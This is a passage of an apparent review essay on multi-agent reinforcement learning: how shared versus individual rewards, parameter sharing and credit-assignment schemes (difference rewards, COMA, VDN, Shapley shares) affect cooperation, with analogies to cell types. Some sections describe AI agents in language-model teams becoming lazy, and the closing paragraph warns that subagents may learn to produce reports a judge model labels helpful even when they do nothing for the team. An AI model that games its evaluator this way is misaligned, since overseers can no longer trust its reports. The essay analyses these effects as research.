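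The agents played two games in groups of five. In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard only if some agents leave it to clean a river, which earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so agents that pick too quickly destroy the supply. Agents learned their policies by reinforcement learning. Over a longer period, an evolutionary program selected policy networks by what each agent earned and reward networks by what the whole group earned.

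Without reward networks, agents ended up earning almost nothing in Cleanup and did badly in Harvest. With random partners, giving each agent its own evolving reward network did not help in Cleanup and helped only moderately in Harvest. These networks evolved to benefit the agents that carried them. Cooperation emerged when the program matched the most cooperative agents with one another. A shared reward network with random partners worked just as well as individual networks with this matching.

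The copies in the number task shared one policy but received separate rewards, and many stopped cooperating. Wang and colleagues' agents had separate policies and a shared reward network, and they cooperated even though the program selected each policy individually. A reward network could spread only if the whole group using it did well. In Cleanup, the network evolved a simple rule that rewarded agents directly for what other agents earned.

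The method requires every agent to know exactly what the others have earned. Real animals and many artificial agents lack this information. The method is also not a close model of group selection, because the policy networks keep moving between groups with different reward networks. Wang and colleagues compare the reward networks to plasmids (pieces of DNA that bacteria can pick up from one another) and to cultural norms.

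### When sharing with everyone does worse

Sharing rewards among all agents can do worse than sharing them within smaller teams, even though full sharing should remove all conflict. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, had six agents play Cleanup in teams of equal size, with each agent receiving its team's average reward. Two teams of three and three teams of two both earned more than one team of six. Six agents on their own did worst, because most of them waited in the orchard for someone else to clean the river.

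The single team of six cooperated but divided the work badly. Usually four agents cleaned and two picked apples, though in two of the eight runs three agents did each job. The smaller teams tended to settle on two cleaners and four pickers, which earned the most. This division still involved conflict, since with three teams of two, one whole team picked apples and relied on the others' cleaning.

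The same researchers also tested 30 agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which helping costs the helper and benefits the partner. When the benefit was five or ten times the cost, agents in teams earned about as much as agents that all shared one reward, and they also cooperated with members of other teams. When the benefit was only twice the cost, they cooperated with teammates and exploited everyone else. Partial sharing did better than full sharing only in Cleanup.

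*Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) explains this by two opposing effects. Suppose that visiting one room turns on a machine in a second room, and only visitors to the second room collect its reward. An agent alone gets nothing when it turns on the machine, so it is slow to learn that doing so is useful. If a teammate is already in the second room to collect the reward, the agent gets a share immediately. More teammates make this more likely.

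But every additional teammate also adds noise. If the members' rewards vary independently, each member's own reward makes up only 1/*n* of the team's average, while the random variation in that average shrinks only with the square root of *n*. A member then needs roughly *n* times as many attempts to detect the effect of its own choice as it would if it saw only its own reward. Radke and colleagues prove that as the team grows without bound, the information a member can get from the average about its own actions falls to zero.

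The experiments fit the theory. In a game with four rooms based on this example, one agent earned 25% of the best possible reward, and a team of two earned 67% of the best possible for its size. Larger teams learned to expect nearly the same reward from every action. In Cleanup, teams of two or four did best, while in a team of six, two agents cleaned the same stretch of river without producing many more apples.

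These experiments changed team size by changing the number of agents in the game, so larger teams were also more crowded. If more agents pick from an orchard of fixed size, the average reward per agent can fall however well they learn. The earlier 2022 study always had six agents and changed only how they shared rewards, so it is better evidence that sharing with everyone can do harm.

Neither study shows that the members of a large team develop different goals. A shared reward leaves the best joint behaviour unchanged but can make it harder to find, which is why OpenAI lowered team spirit early in training. Jha and colleagues also expected the reward signal to become noisier in larger teams, because each copy accounts for less of the outcome. They did not test this, since they always trained with four copies. Engineers can also reduce the noise with methods such as difference rewards, while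 still optimising for the team's result.

The experiments also do not show whether the team of six was learning slowly or was stuck. More training would help if the team was learning slowly. If it was stuck at a person-by-person optimum, where no member can raise the team's reward by changing its policy alone, it would improve only if several members changed at once.

### What the reward experiments leave open

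Jha and colleagues used one network for all members in every team condition, while Radke, Rosseau, Wang and their colleagues gave each agent its own policy. None of these studies varied both parameter sharing and reward sharing on the same task. The number experiment shows that identical weights are not enough to make copies share information, but it cannot determine whether four separate networks would also have reached 93% under a team reward, or whether they would have stopped communicating faster or more slowly under individual rewards.

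These experiments also used small networks, most of which began with no understanding of rewards. A large language model can read a description of its payoffs and respond to it without further training. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested this with a version of Holmström's problem. A model could take a guaranteed reward of 0.35, or give it up and pay a fee to look up a hidden danger that threatened another agent's decision. In one test, the model's partners followed a script that ensured the team would succeed if the model looked up the danger. The model then received a stated share of a team payoff of 1, so looking up the danger earned the model more only if that share exceeded 0.35 plus the fee.

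OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed this threshold almost exactly, never helping when its share was just below it and always helping when its share was just above. Anthropic's Fable 5 helped in 98% of the decisions in which it would lose more than it gained by helping. It correctly identified the more profitable option every time Malenfant asked, so it had not misunderstood. But its willingness to help depended on the setting. When it played the whole game with other models, it looked up the danger in 56% of cases if this was free and in none if the fee was 0.40.

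Malenfant changed the payoffs described in the prompt, whereas Jha and colleagues changed the reward used to train the network and kept the prompt the same. A model can therefore help even when the payoffs in its prompt favor not helping, and a network can learn to withhold help even when its prompt describes a shared reward. It is still unknown whether repeated training on individual rewards would make a model like Fable 5 less helpful, or whether it would keep helping because it understood what its teammates needed.

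## Training experiments that vary parameter sharing, and the comparison of roles with cell types

Some experiments keep the reward fixed and compare teams whose members share one network with teams whose members each have their own. Sharing mostly helps when members should act alike, and it can seriously harm performance when they should act differently. Cells in an animal's body act differently despite having nearly the same genes, which raises the question of how well team members that share a network can do the same.

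### One network, several behaviours

A trained network gives the same output for the same input, whether that output is an action or a probability for each action. Two robots running the same network can therefore settle into different roles only if their inputs differ.

The most direct solution is an identity label. Engineers usually attach a row of numbers to each member's observation, with a 1 in that member's own position and 0s elsewhere. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses such a label so that roles can form among members that share parameters. In the network's first layer, the label works as an offset:

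$$z_i = W o_i + v_i + b.$$

Here $o_i$ is what member $i$ observes, $W$ and $b$ are weights that all members use, and $v_i$ is a set of weights used only with member $i$'s label. Later layers can respond to the offset $v_i$, for example by sending robot 1 left and robot 2 right. Members with labels still share one network, but a few of its weights each affect only one member.

Agents with identical networks may not need labels if their observations differ. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, measured how much more reward a team earned when its members could specialize than when they had to behave identically. The advantage disappeared as they gave the members richer observations, because members with identical networks could then act differently.

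Identical agents can also come to act differently because their histories differ. Suppose two identical robots reach a charging point together, and each chooses at random whether to go first or wait. If they make the same choice, they try again. Once their choices differ, each can store its own choice and keep to it. The chance that they are still tied after ten tries is 1 in 1,024. Each robot's memory must record which choice was its own, because an unlabeled record of both choices would be the same for both robots.

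Cells that start out equivalent can also take on different roles. In the developing gonad of the nematode *C. elegans*, either of two neighbouring cells can become the anchor cell. They signal to each other, and a small chance difference between them grows until one becomes the anchor cell and the other helps to form the uterus.

### A game that defeats a single policy

Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what a team can lose when its members have no such differences to go on. An even number of members, $n$, each choose 0 or 1 once, without observing anything. The team earns 1 if the first half all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the reverse. Otherwise it earns nothing. If every member uses the same policy and chooses 0 with probability $\theta$, the expected reward is

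$$J(\theta) = 2\,\theta^{n/2}(1-\theta)^{n/2}.$$

The product $\theta(1-\theta)$ is largest when $\theta$ is ½, so a shared policy succeeds with probability at most $2/2^n$. This is one half for two members and one eighth for four. Members with their own policies can succeed every time.

The loss is this steep because the team earns the reward only if it divides in one particular way. Often it does not matter which robots do which job, as long as the right number do each. If the team earned 1 whenever any half of its members chose 0, random choice would do much better, though it would still usually fail in larger teams.

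| Members | A fixed half must choose 0, or the reverse | Any half may choose 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| 6 | 1/32 | 5/16 |
| 10 | 1/512 | about 1/4 |

An identity label makes certain success possible again. One policy can then be "choose 0 if your number is in the first half, and 1 otherwise", in line with the proof by Terry and colleagues that a labelled policy can reproduce any set of separate ones. But training still has to find that policy. With two members who choose 0 with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the expected reward is

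$$V = p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1).$$

Without labels, the two probabilities must be equal, and $V$ peaks when both are ½. With labels, they can differ, and the same point is a saddle. Raising $p_1$ to 0.6 and lowering $p_2$ to 0.4 increases $V$ from 0.50 to 0.52, and further updates then widen the gap. The average update at the saddle is zero, so training relies on chance variation between attempts to leave it. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that a shared policy cannot learn the best solution to this two-member game, whereas separate policies can learn it through random gradient updates. In the A/B game, members had to match, so sharing one policy did not rule out any behavior they needed.

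### Why labels help less than they should

*HyperMARL* (Tessera, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) tested labels in two repeated games. One rewarded members for choosing different actions, and the other for choosing the same action. Members could see what the team had chosen in earlier rounds. The table gives average scores over ten training runs.

| Game and number of members | Separate networks | One network | One network with labels |
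|---|---|---|---|
| Different actions, 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Different actions, 4 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Different actions, 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Same action, 2 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Same action, 4 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Same action, 16 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

Labels recovered only a small part of the performance lost through sharing in the first game, and they made matching harder in the second. The networks were small and trained for only 10,000 steps, so the scores partly reflect how fast each arrangement learned.

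Tessera and colleagues attribute the failure to interference between the members' updates. Suppose two robots see the same corridor and the team does best if robot 1 goes left and robot 2 goes right. Robot 1's successes push the weights in $W$ towards going left, and robot 2's push them towards going right. The two effects largely cancel, so the difference between the robots' actions has to come from the label weights. When the researchers gave the network only the labels, without the observations, it did better in the game of different actions at every team size, and the members' updates no longer opposed one another.

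Engineers call this "gradient conflict", but it is not a conflict in Bourke's sense, because both robots receive the same reward and so the same set of weights is best for both. Those weights are hard to reach because training adds up updates that would change the shared weights in different directions. A gene that improves one type of cell and impairs another creates a similar trade-off within a body.

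*HyperMARL* addresses this problem with a second network that takes a member's label as input and generates the weights of that member's policy. All members share the second network, but the policies it generates can differ in all their weights. On a task that required four members to spread out, this method performed as well as separate networks and produced equally varied behaviour. Other methods mask different parts of a shared network for each member. *Prism* (2026) learns these masks during training.

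Masking methods resemble cell differentiation more closely than a plain label does, because two masked members use different parts of one set of weights, as two types of cell use different parts of one genome. The resemblance is weaker in how the differences arise. A cell's type depends largely on its position and on signals from other cells, whereas these methods generally start from an identity that the engineers assign.

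### Sharing everything, nothing, or within groups

The broadest comparison is *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, by Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020). They ran nine learning algorithms on 25 tasks, with and without parameter sharing, and gave every agent the same team reward. The shared networks received labels identifying each agent.

Parameter sharing improved the average score in every group of tasks except simple matrix games, but Papoudakis and colleagues judged that these improvements did not look statistically significant. Some differences on individual tasks were large. MAPPO, a widely used algorithm, scored 27.0 with sharing and 13.8 without it when four robots had to deliver shelves in a warehouse. In a simulated battle of three units against five, it scored 18.2 with sharing and 4.6 without. Sharing made no difference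 in an easier battle of two units against one. COMA, an older algorithm, did worse with sharing in a chase game, scoring 8.7 with it and 19.1 without.

Parameter sharing tended to help more when rewards were rare. Papoudakis and colleagues explain that a shared network learns from every member's experience. If one of four robots happens to deliver a shelf, the update improves the network that all four use. Waibel's clonal robot teams had no such benefit, because they tested fewer genomes than mixed teams.

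In the theoretical analysis in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026), parameter sharing reduces the range of policies that training must search, but changes the estimated amount of data needed only by constant factors. Whether dividing a task among several agents is worthwhile still depends on how independent its parts are.

Updating separate networks at the same time can also lower the team's reward. In an example by Kuba and colleagues, two members each choose a number, and the team earns the product of the two. Suppose their average choices are −0.25 and 0.25, and each update can move an average by up to 1. Given the other's current choice, the first member should move up to 0.75 and the second should move down to −0.75. Either change alone would raise the expected reward from about −0.06 to about 0.19, but making both lowers it to about −0.56. Kuba and colleagues solve this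 by updating members one after another, so that each update accounts for the changes already made.

Separate networks do have an advantage when the best solution requires team members to act differently. In one of the benchmark's matrix games, which lasts 25 rounds, the team earns 10 in a round if one member chooses the first action and the other the third, and 2 if both choose the second. In one version, it loses 25 if both choose the first or both choose the third. With sharing, all nine algorithms averaged about 50, which is what a team earns by always choosing the second action. Without sharing, three averaged about 90 and one averaged 130. These averages are only weak evidence for separate networks, because one or two runs out of five reaching the maximum of 250 would produce them if the other runs scored 50.

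Tasks in which each member controls part of one simulated body provide better evidence. In one such task, one member moves a running robot's front leg and another moves its hind leg. *Prism* reports that separate networks did better than one fully shared network on these tasks. Kuba and colleagues found that sharing led their own method to worse solutions, especially with six members rather than two. They consider this consistent with their $2/2^n$ result, though moving different legs is a different problem from dividing identical members into two halves.

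Engineers can also share parameters only among members with similar jobs. *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues, 2021) automated this with a short stage before training. The members act at random, and one network compresses each member's identity into a few numbers. A second network uses those numbers and that member's current observation and action to predict the member's next observation and reward. Members whose actions lead to similar observations and rewards end up with similar numbers, and a standard clustering method groups them. Each group then trains its own network.

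| Task | Separate networks | One network | One network with labels | One network per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 particles, five colours | −401 | −1,438 | −547 | −372 |
| 16 warehouse robots, two types | 0.3 | 1.0 | 21.3 | 32.3 |
| 10 battle units, three types | 72 | 129 | 168 | 179 |

In the first task, each particle had to move to the landmark of its own colour without seeing that colour. A single shared network without labels could not tell the particles apart. Separate networks learned this task easily but learned almost nothing in the warehouse, where rewards were rare. In the battle, even the unlabelled shared network did better than separate networks. Christianos and colleagues suggest that the units needed to act alike, for example by attacking the same enemy, and that sharing parameters may help members learn from a team reward. Of these tasks, only the battle had a team reward.

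They also checked whether the labelled network was too small. In a ten-member version of the particle task, they increased the network's number of parameters in proportion to the number of colours. The larger network still failed, which supports the explanation that members interfere with one another's learning.

The grouping method finds members that differ from the start, but it cannot separate identical members that should take different roles, a limitation that matters for the comparison with cells. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that measures differences repeatedly during training and regroups the members accordingly. A team with one network per group is more like a partnership between several clones than like a body.

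Labels are most useful when members differ in kind. Terry and colleagues compared several ways of marking the images that members saw in video games, including checkered patterns and inverted colours, with leaving the images unmarked. In a game where bankers and prospectors with different abilities collected gold, the ten best training set-ups all used a marker. In another game, where two identical explorers worked together, six of the ten best used none. They tuned the markers together with many other settings, so these rankings do not isolate the effect of the marker.

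### When specialization pays

Amir and colleagues asked which team rewards make it worthwhile for members to differ. In their model, each member divides a fixed amount of effort among $M$ tasks, and the reward is

$$R = U\big(T(a_1), \dots, T(a_M)\big).$$

The list $a_j$ gives every member's effort on task $j$. The function $T$ turns these efforts into a score for the task, and $U$ combines the task scores into the team reward.

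Suppose four robots search four floors, and the team's reward is the average of the floors' scores. If a floor's score is the effort of the robot that searches it most thoroughly, four specialists that each search a different floor score 1 on every floor. Four robots that each divide their time equally score ¼ on every floor, so specialization raises the reward by ¾. But if a floor's score is the average effort of all four robots, both arrangements earn ¼. Specialization also doesn't raise the reward if only the best-searched floor counts, since all four robots can then search the same one.

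Whether specialization helps depends on how a task's score changes when the same total effort is divided less equally among the members. Specialization helps if the score always rises, except where the best uniform plan is for everyone to do the same single task, and it cannot help if the score never rises. Experiments with simulated football, tag and a task with several goals to capture agreed with this theory. Biologists explain cell types in a similar way, saying that cells benefit from specializing when extra effort on one job brings accelerating returns.

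Some training methods directly encourage differences between members. ROMA (Tonghan Wang and colleagues, 2020) infers a role from what a member observes, and members with similar roles learn similar behaviour. CDS (Chenghao Li and colleagues, 2021) adds a reward for behaviour that reveals which member produced it, and gives each member a small module of its own alongside the shared network. DiCo (Matteo Bettini and colleagues, 2024) adds individual deviations to a shared policy and scales them to a level of diversity that the engineers choose.

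These methods can produce specialists that ordinary training fails to find, but they can also produce differences that the task does not need. Tessera and colleagues object that they change the objective or require engineers to know the right amount of diversity in advance. Natural selection has no separate bonus for having many cell types, whereas a team that earns a bonus for diversity no longer learns only from its success at the task. The team's specialization is therefore weaker evidence that the task required it.

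### Cell types without sterile cells

The comparison is therefore apt for division of labour. A shared network, like a genome, can support several specialized behaviours, and specialization is beneficial only under certain conditions. But most animal cell types are stable and persist through cell division, whereas an engineer can switch the roles of two labelled robots immediately by swapping their labels.

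The comparison of roles with cell types fails for reproduction. An animal's body consists of germ cells, which produce eggs or sperm, and somatic cells, which do not. No member of a trained team can give up reproduction to help the others, because none of them reproduces.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Somatic Cells Under the Dirty Work Hypothesis* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014) describes a computer experiment that evolved digital organisms made up of genetically identical cells, each a small program that could copy itself. Cells could perform computations that helped the whole organism reproduce faster, but this work caused mutations in the cells that did it. When the damage was moderate, some organisms evolved a germ line and a soma. Some of their cells did most of the harmful work and lost the ability to found new organisms, while others did little of it and kept their genetic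 information intact.

Work first became concentrated in cells that could still found a new organism, and those cells lost that ability later. A lineage can therefore evolve division of labour before reproductive division of labour. Teams that share parameters have reached something like the first stage, but ordinary training does not favour the second. Acting in the world does not damage a robot's weights, so keeping some robots idle to protect a clean copy would have no benefit.

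One could instead regard the stored weights as the germ line and every acting member as soma, because the weights persist after the members finish their task and engineers can use them to start a new team. But this division is between the members and the training program, not among the members. The training program also uses every member's experience to change the shared weights, whereas what happens to an animal's skin cells generally does not change the genes in its eggs or sperm.

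The lack of sterile members does not determine whether a team can count as one agent. Gardner and Grafen remark that sterile castes are neither necessary nor sufficient for a superorganism. A clonal group in which every member can reproduce passes all six of their tests, while a colony with sterile workers fails them if two queens compete inside it. By the same reasoning, a team of identical generalists may have no conflicting interests, while a team of highly specialized robots may still have them if each robot is rewarded for its own results.

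## Credit assignment: what dividing the reward shows about conflict

Rewarding members separately can put them in conflict, but engineers do it because a single team reward gives each member very little information about whether its own actions helped. Some methods of credit assignment add that information without changing what is best for any member, while others reward members for choices that leave the team worse off.

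### Noise from teammates

Radke and colleagues showed that a shared reward becomes a noisier signal as the team grows. Suppose each robot in a team picks a room at random, half of the rooms are worth 1 point and the rest nothing, and the team reward is the total. A robot's own choice can change the total by 1 point. The other robots' choices make the total vary with a standard deviation of about 0.87 points in a team of four and about 5 points in a team of 100.

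Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, set two requirements for a member's reward. The reward should be *factored*, meaning a change in the member's own action raises its reward exactly when it raises the team's result. The reward should also be *learnable*, meaning it depends strongly on the member's own action and weakly on everyone else's. Learnability is roughly the effect of the member's action on its reward, divided by the standard deviation that the other members cause in that reward. In the example, learnability is 1.15 for a team of four and 0.20 for a team of 100.

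A team reward is always factored, because every member's reward is the team's result, but it is hard to learn from in a large team. The individual rewards in Jha and colleagues' number task were easier to learn from but were not factored.

### Lazy agents and free riders

A team member sometimes learns to do almost nothing. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, call this the "lazy agent" problem and give the example of two football players rewarded for their team's goals. Suppose one player scores with 50% of its shots and the other with 10%. Each shot the weaker player takes in place of the stronger one lowers the team's expected score by 0.4 goals, so training makes the weaker player shoot less. It then gets little practice, even if practice would have made it the better scorer.

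A free rider gains something by leaving the work to others, as Holmström's workers do when they save themselves effort. The idle football player saves nothing by standing still, so it only looks like a free rider. It gets the same reward as its teammate, so if shooting more would raise the number of goals, it would also raise the player's own reward.

Two of Sunehag and colleagues' findings support this reading. They saw lazy agents even when a single learning program controlled both agents, so there was no second learner to exploit. They also eliminated laziness without changing the reward. In one task, two agents had to fetch objects through a narrow corridor, and one became lazy when each had its own network. When the agents shared weights and had role labels, they learned the task perfectly. Sharing weights probably helped because whatever the more active agent learned also changed the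 network the other used.

Lazy agents also appear in teams of language models. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied ReMA, a method in which one agent plans the solution to a maths problem and a second carries out the steps. Both agents use the same weights with different instructions, and every turn gets credit for the final answer. During training, the second agent often began to leave its turns blank or repeat what the planner had written. The researchers measured its influence by blocking the model's attention to its messages and recording how much the prediction of the next message changed. This influence fell almost to zero. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the trained pair averaged 52.0% on seven maths benchmarks, compared with 55.1% for a single trained agent.

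Zhang and colleagues traced the problem to ReMA's update, which divides the credit for each turn by the number of turns in the conversation. Each turn gets half the credit if a correct answer takes two turns and a quarter if it takes four. Conversations with a lazy agent were shorter early in training, so their turns received more credit when they succeeded. Zhang and colleagues also say that short conversations receive a smaller penalty when they fail, but their formula implies a larger penalty per turn, so the bias explains laziness less completely than they suggest.

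Removing the division was not enough. The researchers also credited messages that influenced the next message, and credited the reasoning agent when discarding its earlier work helped. The full method averaged 58.4%. On four of the benchmarks, the average fell from 50.0% to 45.0% when they restored the division, and to 43.6% when they kept the other changes but dropped the credit for influence. Influence is an imperfect measure of help, since a confident mistake can also strongly affect the next message.

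### Rewards for making a difference

The difference reward makes a team reward more learnable while keeping it factored. In general form, it is

$$D_i = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(c_i, a_{-i}),$$

where $G$ is the team's result, $a_i$ is member $i$'s action, $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of all the others, and $c_i$ is a fixed default, such as not taking part. If member $i$ changes its action, the subtracted term stays the same, so its reward changes by exactly as much as the team's result. In the example with the rooms, the other robots' points cancel out, and each robot's reward is the value of its own room.

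Suppose two members can each stand at site X, worth 3 points, or at site Y, worth 1. The team scores each site once if anyone is there. When both members are at X, the team gets 3, and each member's difference reward is 0 because the team would still get 3 without that member. If one moves to Y, the team gets 4 and the mover's difference reward rises to 1. A member that learns from this reward will therefore move, which also raises the team's score.

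*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* gives the example of a typical resident of Peoria, Illinois, whose actions barely affect the total in a large economy. A reward based on that person's own effect is far easier to learn from than one based on the whole economy. Tumer and Wolpert found a large advantage of this kind in an experiment where 100 agents each had a flawed measuring device and chose whether to include it in a combined measurement. The aim was for the errors to cancel out. Over 1,000 runs of 200 steps, agents with a team reward struggled to learn. Agents did best with a difference reward that compared each agent's action with its average action. With 1,000 agents, this method outperformed a simple search by up to a factor of 20.

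The difficulty is working out what would have happened otherwise. An engineer with a simulator can rerun each attempt without one member, but needs a separate simulation for every member. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) introduced COMA, which avoids this by training a network, called a centralized critic, to predict the team's future reward $Q$ from the state and everyone's actions. COMA then credits member $i$ with

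$$A_i = Q(s, a_i, a_{-i}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\, Q(s, a_i', a_{-i}).$$

The sum is the average result the critic predicts if member $i$ draws a new action from its policy and the others' actions stay the same. Suppose one member is at X and the other chooses X or Y with equal probability. The average is 3.5, so the second member gets −0.5 for choosing X and +0.5 for choosing Y. Amato describes COMA as computing a difference reward from a learned critic instead of a model of the environment.

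The subtracted average does not depend on the action the member actually took, so subtracting it does not bias the gradient, as *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) explains. The update is less noisy but still points, on average, in the same direction. COMA gives members different numbers to learn from, but it still trains them all to increase the same team reward.

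For the same reason, neither COMA nor a difference reward removes the A/B trap. If one member alone switches from B to A, its difference reward falls by 6, as much as the team's result does.

### Dividing a prediction instead of a reward

Sunehag and colleagues' own method, called VDN, leaves the team reward undivided and splits the prediction of future reward into one part per member:

$$Q_{\text{team}} \approx \sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i).$$

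Each $Q_i$ depends only on what member $i$ has observed and done. Training adjusts all the $Q_i$ together so that their sum predicts the team reward. After training, each member chooses the action with the highest $Q_i$, and these choices together give the highest sum.

*Learning to Coordinate via Multiple Graph Neural Networks* (2021) describes the condition behind this approach, called Individual-Global-Max, which requires that the members' separate best choices together make up the team's best choice. Adding the members' values always satisfies this condition. Another method, QMIX, combines the values with a more flexible "mixing network", which satisfies the condition because raising one member's value never lowers the predicted value for the team.

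In the fetching task, the team earned 3 points for each pick-up and 5 for each delivery, whichever agent was responsible. VDN still learned to separate the agents' contributions. One agent's part of the prediction rose just before that agent made a delivery, while the other's generally did not. Over ten runs on each of seven tasks, methods that split the prediction clearly outperformed both a single central controller and agents that learned separately from the team reward.

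In the X/Y example, a sum cannot represent the team's results exactly. Suppose training tries all four combinations equally often. The true results are 3 when both members are at X, 4 when they are apart and 1 when both are at Y. The closest sum, by least squares, predicts 4, 3 and 2, so both members choose X and the team gets 3. QMIX cannot represent these results exactly either, because whether a member should choose Y depends on where the other one is. The members have no conflict, since both would receive more if they separated. They stay together because the program has learned a poor approximation of what the team would earn.

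### Fair shares can create a conflict

A difference reward gives two members nothing if each makes the other redundant, which may seem unfair. The *Shapley value*, from the theory of cooperative games, divides the whole result instead. Imagine that the members join the team one at a time, and credit each with the amount that it adds on joining. A member's Shapley share is its average credit over all possible orders:

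$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big).$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ members, $v(S)$ is what a subset $S$ would achieve, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ join before $i$.

When both members are at X, whoever joins first adds 3 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1.5. If one moves to Y, it adds 1 in either order, so its share falls to 1.

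| | Both at X | One moves to Y |
|---|---|---|
| Team result | 3 | 4 |
| Difference reward, member that moves | 0 | 1 |
| Difference reward, member that stays | 0 | 3 |
| Shapley share, member that moves | 1.5 | 1 |
| Shapley share, member that stays | 1.5 | 3 |

A member that learns from its Shapley share will therefore stay at X. If the other member were at Y, it would still do better at X, getting 3 instead of 0.5, so X is its better choice whatever the other does. Training on these shares leads both members to X, where the team gets 3 instead of 4.

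This is a conflict in Bourke's sense. Each member's share is 3 if the other moves but only 1 if it moves itself, so they differ over who should move. Under a team reward, both would get 4 either way. The conflict arises because the member that moves to Y adds 1 to the team's result but gives up its half of the credit for X. If $n$ members are at a site worth $x$, moving to an unvisited site worth $y$ always helps the team but raises the mover's Shapley share only if $y$ exceeds $x/n$.

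Shapley shares also add up to exactly the team's result, the same restriction that Holmström placed on dividing a team's proceeds. Difference rewards have no required total. In the example, they add up to 0 before the move and 4 after it.

### Credit in teams of language models

Engineers now use several of these ideas to train language models. He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model to find contradictions in software documentation. They planted 20 contradictions in each collection, and a team submitted every pair of passages that any member claimed was contradictory. During training, each team had four members, and its score was the F1 of its submission, which combines *recall* (the share of contradictions found) with *precision* (the share of claims that are correct).

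He and colleagues illustrate three kinds of credit with a simpler score, in which a true claim scores 0.25 and a false one scores −0.0625. The last column also shows the difference rewards for the same run.

| Member's claims | Own score | Team reward | Shapley share | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two true | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.250 |
| One true (duplicate), one false | 0.188 | 0.250 | 0.063 | −0.063 |
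| Three false | −0.188 | 0.250 | −0.188 | −0.188 |

The team reward gives the member with three false claims as much credit as the one with two true claims. A Shapley share penalizes each member for its own false claims. In the main experiment, a member's credit was one quarter team reward and three quarters Shapley share, multiplied by the number of members. Members also passed half of any positive share to teammates whose messages they had cited. After 40 training steps, the researchers tested the model on 16 new document collections.

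| Training | Recall, four members | Precision, four members | F1, four members | F1, eight members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 33.3% | 10.5% | 19.5% |
| Own score | 5.5% | 12.2% | 7.7% | 10.2% |
| Team reward | 8.3% | 15.3% | 10.9% | 15.8% |
| Shapley credit | 9.2% | 58.4% | 15.9% | 20.1% |

Training each member on its own score produced a conflict between individual and team success. An agent trained this way more than doubled its F1 when it worked alone, but teams of such agents did worse than untrained teams. The fall in precision under the team reward is harder to interpret, because making doubtful claims could help the team's score. A further claim is expected to raise F1 if its chance of being correct exceeds half the current F1, which is only about 5% for an untrained team of four. F1 did rise slightly in teams of four under the team reward.

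Shapley credit did best on every measure, although it improved on untrained teams of eight by only 0.6 percentage points in F1. The task probably suited it, because if all contradictions count equally, a member gets more for finding a new one than for sharing the credit for an old one, unlike in the X/Y example. Mixing in team reward in He and colleagues' proportions would not solve that example. Ignoring citations, a member would get 3 if both stay at X and 2.5 if it moves to Y. Moving would earn it more only if the team reward made up more than half of the mixture.

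Shapley credit weakens the incentive to copy, because members that report the same finding split the credit. He and colleagues also write that it removes the incentive, but under their formula some of it remains. If a score counts each true finding once, copying a teammate's finding adds nothing to the team's result but still earns the copier half the credit, or a quarter if it cites its source. A difference reward would give the copier nothing, but it would also give the original finder nothing.

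*From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses another model's judgments to assign credit. In its system, a main agent answers difficult research questions by sending subtasks to subagents, and all of these agents run on one network. During training, the judge model receives the correct answer and each subagent's report and evidence, then labels the report helpful, neutral or harmful. The system attempts each question four times, and, as in Jha and colleagues' method, the team credit is positive for above-average attempts. Subagents with helpful reports receive this credit only when it is positive, those with harmful reports only when it is negative, and those with neutral reports in either case.

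The researchers compared this method with others on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that require extensive web searches.

| Training | Correct answers | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Steps on the longest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 72.5% | 27.1% | 12.9% | 403 |
| Main agent only | 70.4% | 27.4% | 11.2% | 422 |
| All agents, shared team credit | 71.0% | 21.2% | 13.8% | 323 |
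| All agents, judged reports | 73.5% | 31.5% | 9.9% | 244 |

Accuracy improved by only one percentage point over the starting model, but the team needed about 40% fewer steps, counting parallel steps as one. With shared credit, helpful reports became less common and harmful ones more common, as one would expect if training rewarded bad reports in successful attempts and penalized good reports in failed ones.

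Wu and colleagues describe the correct final answer as the only team reward, but their method also indirectly rewards subagents for reports that the judge labels helpful. Suppose a report has no effect on whether the team succeeds, and the team credit is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Before scaling, a report labelled helpful then receives an average credit of +0.5, and one labelled harmful receives −0.5. This reduces noise if the judge is right about what helps, but if the judge makes systematic mistakes, subagents will learn to produce reports that it labels helpful even when they do nothing for the team.

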